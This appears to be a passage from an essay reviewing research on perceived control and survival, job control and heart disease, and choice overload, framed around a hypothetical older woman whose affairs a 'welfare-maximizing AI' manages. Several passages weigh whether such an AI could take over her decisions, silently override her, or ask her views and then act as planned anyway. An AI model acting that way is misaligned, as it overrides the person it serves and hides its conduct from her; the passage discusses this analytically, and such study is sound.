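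*Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality After Age 67* (Veenstra, Løset and Daatland, 2021) linked tax records to a Norwegian survey of people aged 67 to 85, so its adjustment for wealth did not rely on what people said they owned. It also adjusted for age, education, physical health problems, smoking and living with a partner. *Perceived Control Reduces Mortality Risk at Low, Not High, Education Levels* (Turiano, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) used Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), a survey of adults whose average age was 46 when it began. The MIDUS result in the table adjusts for age, sex, race and education, but not for health.

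| Study | People (deaths) | Follow-up | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 22,793 (5,027) | Up to 12 years | Quarter with most control vs. quarter with least | Hazard ratio 0.79 |
| Duan-Porter and colleagues | 7,313 (856) | 4 years | Quarter with most constraints vs. quarter with fewest | Odds ratio 1.45 |
| Veenstra and colleagues | 1,432 (366) | 9.6 years on average | Each standard deviation of control | Hazard ratio 0.83 |
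| Turiano and colleagues | 6,135 (570) | 14 years | Each standard deviation of control | Hazard ratio 0.87 |

An odds ratio compares two groups' odds of dying, where the odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. If 10 percent of people with the fewest constraints died within four years, an odds ratio of 1.45 would mean that about 14 percent of those with the most constraints died in that time.

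The results of all four studies agree in direction but differ in detail. In Duan-Porter and colleagues' analysis, the quarter of participants with the most mastery were about as likely to die as the quarter with the least. Participants who felt more in control of their health, which they rated from 0 to 10, had a lower risk of death.

The link between perceived control and survival does not appear in every country. *Impact of perceived control on all-cause and cardiovascular disease mortality* covers 27,249 people in Poland, Russia and the Czech Republic. Among the Czech and Polish participants, the death rate for men in the lowest fifth of perceived control was 71 percent higher than for men in the highest fifth, and the difference for women was 63 percent. There was no association among the Russian participants.

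Kaspar, Wahl and Diehl (2021), in *Awareness of Age-Related Change as a Behavioral Determinant of Survival Time*, also found no link between sense of control and survival among Germans aged 80 and over, whom they followed for about three and a half years. After the researchers accounted for health, people who thought their lives depended more on chance lived somewhat longer. The participants had already outlived most of their generation, and the questionnaire had only two items about being in control of one's own life, so we can infer little from this result about people of 65.

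### How many deaths a hazard ratio of 0.79 means

A hazard ratio does not measure how many people die. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 people with a low sense of control die within ten years, and the hazard ratio stays at 0.79 throughout.

- The chance of surviving with a low sense of control is 0.80.
- With a high sense of control it is 0.80 to the power of 0.79, which is about 0.838.
- So about 162 of every 1,000 people with a high sense of control die, or 38 fewer.

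Perhaps 20 in 1,000 younger people would die in that time, so the same ratio means about 4 fewer deaths per 1,000. Both figures are based on the assumption that the sense of control causes the entire difference.

Even if a sense of control does affect survival, it adds little to a medical model's predictions of who will die. Duan-Porter and colleagues tested how often their model gave a higher risk to a person who died than to a person who survived. The medical model did so for 81.5 percent of such pairs, and adding beliefs about control raised the figure to 81.7 percent. This small gain doesn't rule out a real effect, because age and illness already predict death so well that there is little room for improvement.

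### How a belief could prolong life

The most obvious way a sense of control could affect survival is through health behavior. Someone who thinks nothing she does affects her health has little reason to exercise or stop smoking. Merin, Schiloski and Lachman (2025), in *Sense of Control and Cognitive Aging*, report that an index of exercise, smoking, sleep, blood pressure and similar factors statistically explained links between sense of control and nine-year changes in memory, physical functioning and chronic illness. But the index also includes stress, relationships and purpose in life, so behavior may explain only part of these links.

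*The positive influence of sense of control* (2021) looked at 35 outcomes in the Health and Retirement Study. People with a greater sense of control later exercised more and slept better, but they were no less likely to smoke or binge drink. They also had a lower risk of stroke and lung disease, but not of heart disease or cancer. If people who feel in control live longer because they look after themselves, we might expect a difference in smoking and heart disease too. But people might feel in control of their health without caring much about it, so *The Paradoxical Role of Perceived Control in Late Life Health Behavior* considers the value people place on health alongside their sense of control.

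This pathway requires some real control. Feeling in control can get Ruth out for a walk, but she benefits only if the walk is good for her heart. A system could also get her to walk in other ways, such as reminding her every morning or arranging for a friend to come along, and she could then get the same benefit without feeling any more in control of her life.

A sense of control might also protect people from stress. *Lifetime Trauma, Perceived Control, and All-Cause Mortality* (Elliot, Turiano and colleagues, 2018) studied 4,961 MIDUS participants, of whom 552 died over about ten years. The researchers counted traumatic experiences such as childhood abuse, assault, combat and the death of a child. Each additional experience was associated with a death rate about 14 percent higher among people with low mastery, but with no clear increase among people with high mastery. This resembles the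 immunization of rats that had controlled a shock, although nobody knows whether the people with high mastery had controlled anything during their traumas.

Social ties are a third possibility. In *The positive influence of sense of control*, people who felt more in control were later less lonely and saw more of their friends, but not of their children or other relatives. People who feel in control might also make better use of medical care, for example by going to the doctor sooner. Duan-Porter and colleagues cite evidence that such people manage some chronic illnesses better. But none of the four main studies included doctor visits or whether people took their medicine, so they can't show how much the use of medical care matters.

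### Whether illness comes first

Suppose Ruth has undiagnosed heart failure. She gets breathless on the stairs, gives up her choir, and begins to feel that she has little control over her life. Three years later she dies. In a cohort study, she would count as a person with a low sense of control who died early, although heart failure caused both the feeling and the death. Veenstra and colleagues accept that low control scores near the end of life may reflect a realistic judgment of one's situation.

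Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering the canvas of life*, examined whether health affects sense of control among 13,771 people in the Health and Retirement Study. Changes in physical limitations, eyesight and sleep problems over four years predicted changes in sense of control four years later. So failing health probably makes people feel less in control, though feeling in control could also affect health.

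Researchers have three main ways of dealing with this problem. The simplest is to leave out everyone who died in the first year or two. The link should then shrink or vanish if it was due to people who were already dying when they filled in the questionnaire. But Ruth took three years to die, so she would still be in the data, and dementia can develop for longer than that. Li and colleagues do not report this check. The people who died in their study did so an average of about six and a half years after their first survey, and in MIDUS the average was eight years. These gaps make imminent death an unlikely explanation for most of the link, but they don't rule out slow illnesses.

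The second way is to compare people who were equally healthy at the start. Based on the numbers of deaths that Li and colleagues report, the quarter with the most control died at a rate about 57 percent lower than the quarter with the least. After adjustment for health, education, exercise and the other factors they measured, the difference was 21 percent. Since these factors explained so much of the gap, unmeasured ones could plausibly explain much of what is left. For instance, a survey can record that someone has had cancer without recording how far it has spread.

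Other studies also found smaller links after adjustment. In Norway, the hazard ratio went from 0.72 before adjustment to 0.83 after full adjustment. Elliot and colleagues found a ratio of 1.33 for people who perceived more constraints, but this fell to 1.06, too close to 1 to mean much, when they adjusted for health, mood, personality, social support, smoking and drinking.

Adjustment can also remove part of a real effect. If feeling in control leads people to exercise, and exercise helps them live longer, then comparing only people who exercise equally leaves out the benefit that comes through exercise. Turiano and colleagues also point out that they measured health and sense of control at the same time, so they can't tell which came first. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the adjusted figure.

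The third way is to look at changes in a person's sense of control. *The positive influence of sense of control* compares people who had the same sense of control in 2006 or 2008 but different levels four years later, then follows them for another four years. Those with a higher sense of control at the second survey were less likely to die. This method deals with lifelong differences in personality or upbringing better than a single survey does, but the analysis adjusted for people's health at the first survey, not the second. Someone who learned in 2009 that she had a serious illness might feel less in control in 2010 and die in 2013, and her death would still count as evidence for the benefits of control.

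### The causal claim in the 2025 study

Li and colleagues also analyzed changes in scores. Compared with people whose scores stayed the same, those whose scores rose had a hazard ratio of 0.58, and those whose scores fell had a ratio of 1.81. These effects are much larger than those in the rest of the study, but the analysis gives little support to Li and colleagues' claim that it confirms a causal link.

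The problem is that Li and colleagues measured change between the first and last surveys and counted deaths over the same years. For people who died before the 2018 survey, the last score presumably came from an earlier one, which some of them must have answered when they were already seriously ill. About 84 percent of deaths were among people whose scores had fallen, which is what we would expect if dying people lose their sense of control.

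People whose scores rose also had to survive until a later survey to be counted in that group, so including the years before that survey makes the group look healthier than it is. Follow-up averaged 9.6 years for people whose scores rose and 6.4 years for those whose scores stayed the same, so this may have affected the comparison.

The main result, the ratio of 0.79, doesn't have these problems because the first survey came before the deaths. However, the lists of adjustments for both analyses omit age. Older people tend to feel less in control and are much more likely to die, so age could explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues write elsewhere that they adjusted for age, and they found the link in separate analyses by age and sex, which is somewhat reassuring. Even with perfect adjustment for age, an observational study could not rule out that undetected illness came first.

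### Who benefits, and from what

In MIDUS, a stronger sense of control was associated with a lower risk of death among people with less education, but there was no detectable association among those with roughly a college degree or more. Turiano and colleagues had considered this possibility in advance, reasoning that educated people's money, medical care and healthy surroundings might matter so much that their beliefs about control add little.

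If that is the reason, a welfare-maximizing AI could make a sense of control less important for survival by giving everyone those advantages. Ruth might then live just as long whether or not she felt in charge. The Norwegian study provides some evidence against this, since a sense of control predicted survival after adjustment for wealth and education in a country with a generous welfare state.

All of these studies measured how much control people believed they had, and none checked whether those beliefs were accurate. People with high scores presumably include many whose decisions do shape their lives and some who overestimate their influence. A hazard ratio of 0.79 could come from either group or both.

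Duan-Porter and colleagues suggest that perceived constraints may have predicted death better than mastery because people judge their constraints more accurately. If so, real limits on people's lives may have done the harm. But the link between perceived constraints and death nearly vanished when Elliot and colleagues adjusted for health and the other factors. Many of those limits may therefore have been illnesses, which a system could treat without leaving Ruth in charge of anything.

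## Control over one's work and health

Researchers can more easily judge how much say a job gives someone than how much control she has over her life as a whole. A bus driver has to follow a route and a timetable, whether or not he feels in control. Studies of work can therefore check people's sense of control against other evidence about their jobs, which the surveys of older people did not do.

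### Karasek's demand-control model

Before the late 1970s, some researchers studied how much say workers had in their work, and others studied how much pressure they were under. Karasek (1979), in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, argued that studying either one alone had led to contradictory results. For example, executives and assembly-line workers can both have stressful jobs but differ in how satisfied they are.

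His demand-control model describes jobs on two dimensions. Job demands are the pressures of the work, such as having to work fast, having too little time or getting conflicting instructions. Job control, which he also called decision latitude, has two parts. Formazin, Martus and colleagues (2025), in *The Cross-Sectional Association of Scales from the Job Content Questionnaire 2*, call them decision authority, meaning workers' influence over their work, and skill discretion, meaning how far they use and develop their abilities. If we call each dimension high or low, we get four kinds of job:

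| | Low demands | High demands |
|---|---|---|
| Low control | Passive: a night guard at an empty warehouse | High strain: a waiter in a crowded restaurant |
| High control | Low strain: a furniture restorer with few deadlines | Active: a surgeon in a busy hospital |

Karasek predicted that high-strain jobs would do the most damage to mental health. Heavy demands put people in a state of readiness to act, and he thought this turns into mental strain if the job gives them no way to act on it. He also predicted that people in active jobs would learn new ways of behaving, at work and outside it, while people in passive jobs would become less active in general. He cited research on learned helplessness to support the prediction about passive jobs.

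Ruth's life under open management looks a lot like a passive job, because the system asks little of her and makes the decisions itself. Under Karasek's model, her main risk would be gradually doing less, rather than becoming anxious or exhausted.

### Whether demands and control interact

Suppose 10 percent of people in low-strain jobs are exhausted. Heavy demands alone raise this to 20 percent, and low control alone raises it to 15 percent. If the two effects are additive, people with both problems get both increases, so 25 percent of them are exhausted. If the figure is 40 percent instead, heavy demands and low control interact, and each makes the other more harmful.

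If the effects of pressure and low control are additive, taking away someone's control does the same harm in an easy job as in a hard one. But if low control hurts people only when they are under pressure, a welfare-maximizing AI could take over their decisions without harming them, as long as it also removed the pressure.

Karasek proposed that strain equals the excess of demands over control. He admitted that this relationship is often impossible to tell apart from a simple additive effect. He found only moderate evidence of an interaction for depression and exhaustion, but clearer evidence for job dissatisfaction.

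Later research on heart disease also gives little support to an interaction between demands and control. *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease* (Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies. Three of them tested whether high demands and low control multiply each other's effects, and none found a significant interaction. So there is little reason to think that lighter demands would make a loss of control harmless.

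### Depression, exhaustion and job satisfaction

Karasek tested his model on surveys of working men in the United States in 1972 and in Sweden in 1968 and 1974. He left women out because housework complicated the relationship between their jobs and their mental health. The table gives his estimates of how common symptoms were among the tenth of men with the most job strain and the tenth with the least.

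| Symptom | Most job strain | Least job strain |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, United States | 43% | 17% |
| Depression, Sweden | 30% | 11% |
| Exhaustion, United States | 34% | 11% |
| Exhaustion, Sweden | 49% | 20% |

Swedish men in high-strain jobs also took more sick days and used more tranquilizers and sleeping pills. Dissatisfaction was about six times as common among the most strained tenth as among the least strained. Men in passive jobs were also more often dissatisfied, but not markedly more often depressed or exhausted. If this carries over to Ruth, a questionnaire about symptoms could miss the harm open management does to her.

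A depressed man may describe his job as worse than it is, so Karasek replaced the Swedish workers' own answers with government experts' ratings of their occupations, and got roughly the same results. But the experts rated how much education each occupation required, and the workers' own scores combined the skill their job needed with whether they found it repetitive. Neither measured whether the men could make decisions, so the similar results don't show whether real control matters or only the sense of it. They show that men in skilled, varied jobs had fewer symptoms, which might be because their work was more interesting or better paid.

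The American survey did ask about decisions. When Karasek separated decision authority from the use of skills, the two had similar links with symptoms. But both measures came from the men's own reports, so they measure only the sense of control.

Recent surveys have found similar patterns. *International Empirical Validation and Value Added of the Multilevel Job Content Questionnaire* (Formazin, Dollard and colleagues, 2025) found that German and Australian workers with high job strain had worse health, including more burnout and depression. It found only limited support for the prediction that workers in active jobs would be more satisfied and committed than those in passive ones. The other 2025 study by Formazin's group surveyed 2,326 employees in the German city of Bochum using a revised version of Karasek's questionnaire. Five of the questionnaire's scales together explained 44 percent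 of the variation in burnout. We can't attribute all of this to control, because the questionnaire also covers demands and support, and exhausted people may judge every part of their job more harshly.

In *Organizational structure, worker participation, and health*, Raposo, Kneck and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,859 employees of Japanese hospitals about their discretion over their own work and their chance to express opinions. Each extra point of discretion, on a scale from 0 to 4, was associated with 38 percent higher odds of better self-rated health. Each extra point for expressing opinions was associated with 49 percent higher odds.

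Discretion averaged 2.32 in hospitals run by a federation of consumer cooperatives and 1.87 in public hospitals, which are more hierarchical. This suggests that the answers partly reflect how the hospitals are run, not just the staff's mood, although the cooperative hospitals also had older staff and more part-timers.

The survey result for opinions doesn't show whether it would help Ruth if a welfare-maximizing AI asked what she thinks and then did what it was going to do anyway. Staff who felt able to speak up may have seen managers change their plans as a result, which would have given them some real control.

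### Autonomy at work

Someone can have little job control and still be autonomous in the sense of self-determination theory, like a nurse who follows a strict protocol because she is convinced it saves lives.

Hagger and McAnally Star (2026), in *Self‐Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes*, combined 192 studies of autonomy and the theory's other two needs at work. They tested the prediction that when managers support these needs, employees' needs are better satisfied, which makes them more willing to do their work. This willingness should then improve their wellbeing, engagement, performance and job satisfaction, and reduce burnout and turnover. The correlations fit this chain of effects, though its strength varied with the type of work and the country.

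If the chain is right, the nurse should do well in her job even though the protocol makes most of the decisions. But like most of the theory's evidence, the analysis is based on correlations, so it can't show that the effects occur in this order. The support in the model is also support as employees perceive it, so a manager who only pretends to take their views seriously would score as well as a sincere one until employees noticed.

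### Heart disease among civil servants

Much of the research on control at work is about heart disease, because mood affects medical diagnoses less than it affects answers about burnout.

The best-known evidence comes from Whitehall II, a study of British civil servants that began in 1985. Its participants were 10,308 office staff aged 35 to 55 in 20 London departments, from support staff to the most senior officials (*Work Characteristics and Personal Social Support as Determinants of Subjective Well-Being*). An earlier study of civil servants had found more deaths from heart disease among men in lower grades. According to *Contribution of job control and other risk factors to social variations* (1997), the usual coronary risk factors accounted for only about a quarter of this difference. Low job control was one possible explanation for the rest.

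*Low job control and risk of coronary heart disease in Whitehall II* (Bosma, Marmot and colleagues, 1997) found that civil servants with low job control were more likely to develop heart disease. Employment grade, the usual risk factors and a general tendency towards negative feelings could not explain the link. Job demands had no link with heart disease, which does not fit Karasek's model well but suggests that control matters by itself. Low control also predicted heart disease when it was measured by independent assessments of people's jobs.

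There are two reasons for caution. Participants reported some of the heart disease themselves in questionnaires, and people who worry about their health may be quicker to report both chest pain and a bad job. The results also changed with time. After an average of 11 years, high demands predicted heart disease among the same civil servants, and low control did so less consistently.

### The pooled cohorts

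*Job strain as a risk factor for coronary heart disease* (Kivimäki, Nyberg and colleagues, 2012) pooled individual records from 13 European cohorts rather than relying on one group of office workers. Ten of the cohorts had unpublished results on this question, and including them reduced the bias that arises because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Of the 197,473 participants, 15 percent had job strain, meaning above-average demands and below-average control for their cohort. Over about seven and a half years, 2,358 people had a first heart attack or died of heart disease.

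People with job strain had a hazard ratio of 1.23 compared with everyone else. The ratio was 1.43 in the published cohorts and 1.16 in the unpublished ones, so earlier reviews probably exaggerated the risk. Illness that was already developing does not seem to explain the link, since the ratio rose to 1.31 when the researchers left out the first three years of follow-up. People often cut their working hours in the years before a heart attack, which may make their jobs look less demanding than they were.

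A ratio of 1.23 means few extra cases at these ages. If 15 in 10,000 workers without job strain develop heart disease in a year, about 18 in 10,000 with job strain will. We can also work out what share of all cases job strain would account for if it caused the whole difference. With f as the proportion of workers who have job strain and HR as the hazard ratio:

share = f(HR − 1) / [1 + f(HR − 1)] = (0.153 × 0.23) / (1 + 0.153 × 0.23) = 0.034

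That is 3.4 percent of cases. Kivimäki and colleagues compare it with 36 percent for smoking in another large study.

People in jobs with little control often have other problems at work. In *Effort-reward imbalance at work and incident coronary heart disease*, Dragano, Siegrist and colleagues (2017) used 11 cohorts to study people who put a lot into their work and get little pay, recognition or security in return. Compared with people who had neither this imbalance nor job strain (high demands with little control), the hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.16 for people with one of the two and 1.41 for people with both. An employer who gave workers more control but still underpaid them would probably leave much of the risk in place.

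### Job titles instead of questionnaires

Bonde and colleagues set out to judge whether job strain really causes heart disease. They accepted only studies with medically verified heart disease that had adjusted for age, sex and social position. These are their main results, next to the 2012 analysis:

| Source | What people had | How researchers measured it | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
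| Kivimäki and colleagues | Job strain | Questionnaire | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) |
| Bonde and colleagues | Job strain | Any method | 1.14 (1.06–1.23) |
| Bonde and colleagues | Low control | Any method | 1.10 (1.03–1.18) |
| Bonde and colleagues | High demands | Any method | 1.03 (0.96–1.11) |
| Bonde and colleagues | Job strain | Questionnaire | 1.18 (1.06–1.32) |
| Bonde and colleagues | Job strain | Job title | 1.06 (0.99–1.13) |

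The two analyses agree better than the first two rows suggest. The figure of 1.23 is adjusted only for age and sex, and it falls to 1.17 after adjustment for social position, close to the 1.18 that Bonde and colleagues found for questionnaires. The agreement is partly due to the two analyses including some of the same cohorts.

The separate results for demands and control are another reason to doubt that the two interact. If high demands multiplied the risk by 1.03 and low control multiplied it by 1.10, people with both would have a relative risk of 1.13, almost exactly what the review found for job strain. This check is rough because the estimates come from different sets of studies, but it suggests that low control accounts for most of the small risk associated with job strain.

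The last two rows matter most for distinguishing real control from a sense of control. In the studies behind the last row, researchers looked up each person's job title in a job-exposure matrix, a table that scores every occupation for demands and control. The scores come from experts or from the average answers of many people in the same occupation, so two drivers on the same bus route get the same score even if one is cheerful and the other feels powerless.

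With this method, the extra risk was about a third of that found with questionnaires. One explanation is that heart disease depends more on how much control people feel they have than on how much their jobs allow. If so, silent override might protect Ruth's heart as well as effective choice would. Another explanation is that unhappy or unwell people report less control and also get more heart disease, for reasons unrelated to control. A hard childhood, for example, could lead to both, and few of the studies accounted for it.

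However, job titles can also hide a real effect. Two nurses with the same title may have very different amounts of control if one has a domineering supervisor. Suppose job strain really raises the risk by 18 percent, and that half the people in the occupations a matrix classes as strained have job strain, compared with 15 percent of people in other occupations.

- The average risk in the "strained" occupations is 1 + 0.50 × 0.18 = 1.09 times that of a worker without job strain.
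- In the other occupations it is 1 + 0.15 × 0.18 = 1.027 times.
- The matrix study would find a relative risk of 1.09 / 1.027 = 1.06.

So a true relative risk of 1.18 could easily look like 1.06. The gap between the two methods could also be due to chance, since a gap that large would arise about one time in ten if both measured the same effect.

Even in very large studies, education can confound the link between job strain and heart disease. *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease* studied 1.66 million Danish employees and found a hazard ratio of 1.10 for job strain (interval 1.07 to 1.13). It used a matrix that rates strain by occupation, so the workers' moods can't explain the result. But people in low-control occupations usually have less education too, and Bonde and colleagues report that the link disappeared when the Danish researchers adjusted for education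 as well as income.

Bonde and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a causal effect is limited and that any true effect is probably small. That seems right for heart disease, and it fits the rat experiments, where control did not affect heart rate or stress hormones. Control at work could still have a sizeable effect on depression or satisfaction, where the differences between jobs are much larger.

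### Changing how much say workers have

Bonde and colleagues report that nobody has completed a large workplace trial on heart disease, despite years of calls for one. Such a trial would have to follow thousands of workers for many years, and employers would have to keep its conditions in place through every reorganization.

Smaller intervention studies have measured warning signs instead. *Psychosocial stress at work and cardiovascular diseases*, an overview of earlier reviews, mentions limited evidence that blood pressure, stress hormones and blood fats improved when employers gave workers more say or reduced their time pressure. Since some programs reduced time pressure, the improvements may not be due to greater control.

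Researchers can also study people whose jobs change in the ordinary course of events. Karasek compared Swedish men's answers in 1968 and 1974. Exhaustion and depression generally increased as the men got older, but they declined among men whose job strain had fallen. This makes it less likely that fixed traits, such as an anxious personality, explain his results. Some men may have found better jobs because their health had improved, though Karasek points out that many changes came from automation or reorganization rather than the workers' choice.

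In the Danish study, people who had moved into job strain from one year to the next had a hazard ratio of 1.20 in the following year, compared with people who had never had it. The ratio was also 1.20 for people who had moved out of job strain, but only 1.07 for those who had stayed in it. If control protected the heart quickly, leaving a strained job should have helped. Perhaps changing jobs is stressful in itself, or people who change jobs are less healthy to begin with. A year may also be too short to show an effect on a disease that takes decades to develop.

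Karasek's model suggests that giving workers more control may not reduce strain if the demands on them also rise. Suppose a waiter's job scores 7 for demands and 3 for control, so demands exceed control by 4. The restaurant lets the waiters organize their own shifts, which raises control to 5. It also cuts a supervisor and gives the waiters her paperwork, which raises demands to 9. Demands still exceed control by 4, so the model predicts as much strain as before. A researcher who measured only control and strain might conclude that control doesn't matter.

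A welfare-maximizing AI could make the same mistake with Ruth. If it gave her back her finances along with the forms, deadlines and phone calls, she might be more stressed than she was under open management. Under effective choice, the AI could do the paperwork and leave her the decisions, which would make managing her money more like the furniture restorer's job than the waiter's.

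## When more choice does not help

If the AI system does Ruth's paperwork and leaves her the investment decisions, she still has thousands of funds to choose from. She may also one day have to decide whether doctors should keep a dying relative alive. Psychologists have found that people can be less happy when they have many options, or when they have to decide something terrible themselves. But most experiments on the number of options compare people who choose from a few with people who choose from many. Both groups decide for themselves, so these experiments don't test whether people would do better if somebody else decided.

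### Jams, essays and chocolates

Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiments in 2000. In an upscale grocery store, they set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for $1 off a jar. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, report that the larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3 percent of those who saw it bought a jam with the coupon, compared with 30 percent of those who saw the smaller one.

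In another experiment, students could write an essay for extra credit. Of those given 6 topics to choose from, 74 percent wrote the essay, compared with 60 percent of those given 30. The students with fewer topics also wrote better essays.

In the third experiment, people picked a chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those with 30 options enjoyed the choice more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, while those with 6 options rated theirs 6.3. When the experimenters offered to pay them in chocolates instead of money, 12 percent of the people with 30 options accepted, compared with 48 percent of those with 6.

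Psychologists call this pattern choice overload, and it may also affect retirement savings. In 2004 Iyengar and two colleagues reported that American employees were less likely to join their company's retirement plan when it offered more investment funds, though companies that offer many funds may differ in other ways. If the number of funds did cause the difference, the system has a good reason to show Ruth six funds instead of six hundred, but not to pick one for her.

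Iyengar and Lepper also found that people given a chocolate they had not chosen were less satisfied than those who had picked from six. The simplest explanation is that people who choose are more likely to get a flavor they like. That would also explain why choosing made no difference with Klusowski and colleagues' identical-looking chocolates. A system that knew Ruth's tastes well could give her this benefit without asking her.

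### Failed replications and an average of zero

Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket and found no choice overload. He found none with jelly beans or wine either. His dissertation, *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice*, also describes six laboratory experiments with 595 people, in which he looked for conditions that would reliably produce overload. He ruled out most of the conditions he tested.

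Scheibehenne and two colleagues later combined 50 experiments in which 5,036 participants chose among things like wines, charities and dating partners. The small sets averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. The average standardized effect of larger sets was 0.02 (95 percent interval −0.09 to 0.12), where positive values mean choice overload.

An average of zero doesn't mean that extra options never matter. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated how much the true effect varied between experiments, apart from chance, and got a variance of 0.12. The standard deviation is therefore √0.12 = 0.346. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of them lie between these values:

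0.02 − 1.96 × 0.346 = −0.66 and 0.02 + 1.96 × 0.346 = 0.70

Extra options might make people clearly worse off in some situations and clearly better off in others, but a few extreme results produced most of the spread in results. When the researchers left out the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed near zero, and the share of the variation that chance could not explain fell from 68 to 22 percent.

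### When overload appears

Some of the 50 experiments tested an easy and a hard version of the same choice. The table shows four of them, with the effects Scheibehenne and colleagues calculated.

| Options | Easier version | Effect | Harder version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | People had an ideal chocolate in mind | −0.36 | They had no ideal in mind | 0.72 |
| Pencils | 1 feature described | −0.12 | 6 features described | 0.81 |
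| MP3 players | 4 features described | −0.28 | 9 features described | 0.54 |
| Chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 | Time pressure | 1.21 |

Some of these numbers are very uncertain. The largest, for people under time pressure, comes from only 21 participants. But the pattern fits a larger analysis by Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015). *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* covered 99 results from 7,202 people and found more overload when the options were complex, the task was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or people mainly wanted to save effort. After allowing for these conditions, it found a significant overall effect, unlike the 2010 analysis.

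Both analyses can be right, because overload in hard choices and a benefit in easy ones could cancel out in the 2010 average. It would still be useful to know which choices cause overload, just as doctors would want to know which patients a drug harms even if its average effect were zero.

But neither analysis can show how common overload is in daily life, because that depends on how often people face the harder kinds of choice. Experimenters often used exotic products so that people could not pick a familiar favorite. Ruth knows which jam she likes, so 24 jars should not trouble her. She is much less likely to know which investment fund she prefers, and each fund comes with a long list of features.

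Overload is a surprising result, so selective publication may also have made it look stronger than it is. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Scheibehenne and colleagues found that effects in journal articles leaned towards overload by about 0.27 standard deviations more than effects in unpublished work. Newer experiments were also less likely to show overload than older ones.

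In 2014 Uri Simonsohn and colleagues used another check for this problem. If an effect is real, significant results should often pass the usual threshold easily, rather than barely. They concluded that the evidence offered little support for overload. Chernev and colleagues drew their data from earlier research, so publication bias could have affected their results too. It could also have exaggerated the differences between easy and hard choices, since experiments that find such a difference are easier to publish.

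Evidence from real shops is also mixed. Scheibehenne and colleagues report that when retailers cut the number of products, sales sometimes rose but often fell or stayed the same.

### Why extra options might make people less happy

Suppose Ruth would rate each jam from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and can tell which one she likes best. With n jams, her favorite will score 100n/(n + 1) on average, and her second choice 100(n − 1)/(n + 1).

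| Number of jams | Favorite | Second choice | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | – | 0 |
| 6 | 86 | 71 | 15 |
| 24 | 96 | 92 | 276 |

She gains 36 points by picking from 6 jams instead of receiving one at random. Another 18 jams gain her only 10 more points, and she has many more pairs to compare. If we subtract one point for the effort of looking at each jam, she ends up with 80 points from 6 jams and 72 from 24. She would do best with 9 jams, for a total of 81 points.

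*Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* (2026) describes a similar account, the evaluation-cost model, in which each extra option adds effort but less and less benefit. In this model, people should stop looking when another option isn't worth the effort. Ruth could look at nine jams and ignore the other 15, so a bigger display should never make her worse off.

People often take shortcuts, such as picking the first option that is good enough or quickly ruling out anything too expensive. Scheibehenne and colleagues suggest this could explain why many experiments find no overload. People who don't take shortcuts may suffer more from overload, but making the comparison easier may not be enough to help them. The 2026 paper, which recorded brain activity and eye movements, reports that reducing the mental demands of a choice did not reduce overload, apparently because people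 conserved effort. So if an AI system summarized every fund for Ruth, she might not find choosing one any more pleasant. Sorting the funds into categories might work better, since in one experiment extra options lowered satisfaction only when they were unsorted.

Regret could also play a part. With 24 jams, Ruth's second choice is almost as good as her favorite, so she may keep wondering whether she picked the right one. She may also expect more from a large display. If she hopes for a perfect jam, one that scores 96 could disappoint her, even though it is better than anything she would have found among six.

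People may also worry about defending their choice. Scheibehenne and colleagues describe an experiment in which overload appeared when participants knew they would have to justify what they picked. Under effective choice, Ruth might feel she has to justify herself to a system that keeps telling her she is making a mistake. The system could reduce this pressure by giving its advice only once.

### People who want the best

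Barry Schwartz and colleagues (2002) distinguished maximizers, who try to find the best option, from satisficers, who stop at one that is good enough. *Too Many Doors, and Too Few*, a paper on career decisions, cites a study of students looking for their first job after graduation. The maximizers accepted jobs that paid about 20 percent more but felt worse throughout the search.

This result is awkward for anyone who measures wellbeing only by how people feel, because the maximizers searched longer and earned more but felt worse. However, researchers can't randomly assign people to be maximizers. Anxiety may make some students search longer, and those students might have felt just as bad with a short list.

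Scheibehenne and colleagues report that experiments did not confirm the plausible idea that long lists of options are hardest on maximizers, people who like to get the best. So a welfare-maximizing AI would have little basis for limiting Ruth's options just because she is a maximizer. If searching makes her unhappy, she could ask the AI to search for her and still make the final choice herself.

### Too little choice

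Very short lists have disadvantages too. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* (2025) offered people 1, 4 or 16 exercises meant to improve their mental health. Those offered 4 or 16 were more satisfied with their decision than those offered one, and they seemed more likely to do an exercise. Having a choice may have made them feel more autonomous, or they may have been more likely to find an exercise that suited them. People offered one exercise could still decline it, so they had some control.

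Elena Reutskaja and Robin Hogarth proposed that satisfaction first rises and then falls as the number of options grows. According to IESE, the Spanish business school where Reutskaja works, most earlier research had compared up to six options with more than 25, skipping the middle of the range. Reutskaja and Hogarth's results with gift boxes fit their proposal, but Scheibehenne and colleagues found no sign of this pattern across the 50 experiments they analyzed. The best number of options probably depends on what people are choosing and how well they know what they want.

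Reutskaja, Nathan Cheek, Iyengar and Schwartz later surveyed 7,436 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States to find out whether people outside the laboratory think they have too much choice. The survey covered six kinds of choice. In most countries, and for most kinds of choice, people more often wanted more options than fewer. Only Americans commonly reported having too many. Behavioral Scientist's *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem* reports that even in the United States, homes and soft drinks were the only choices for which many people reported overload. Russians reported overload 6 percent of the time and Indians 5 percent.

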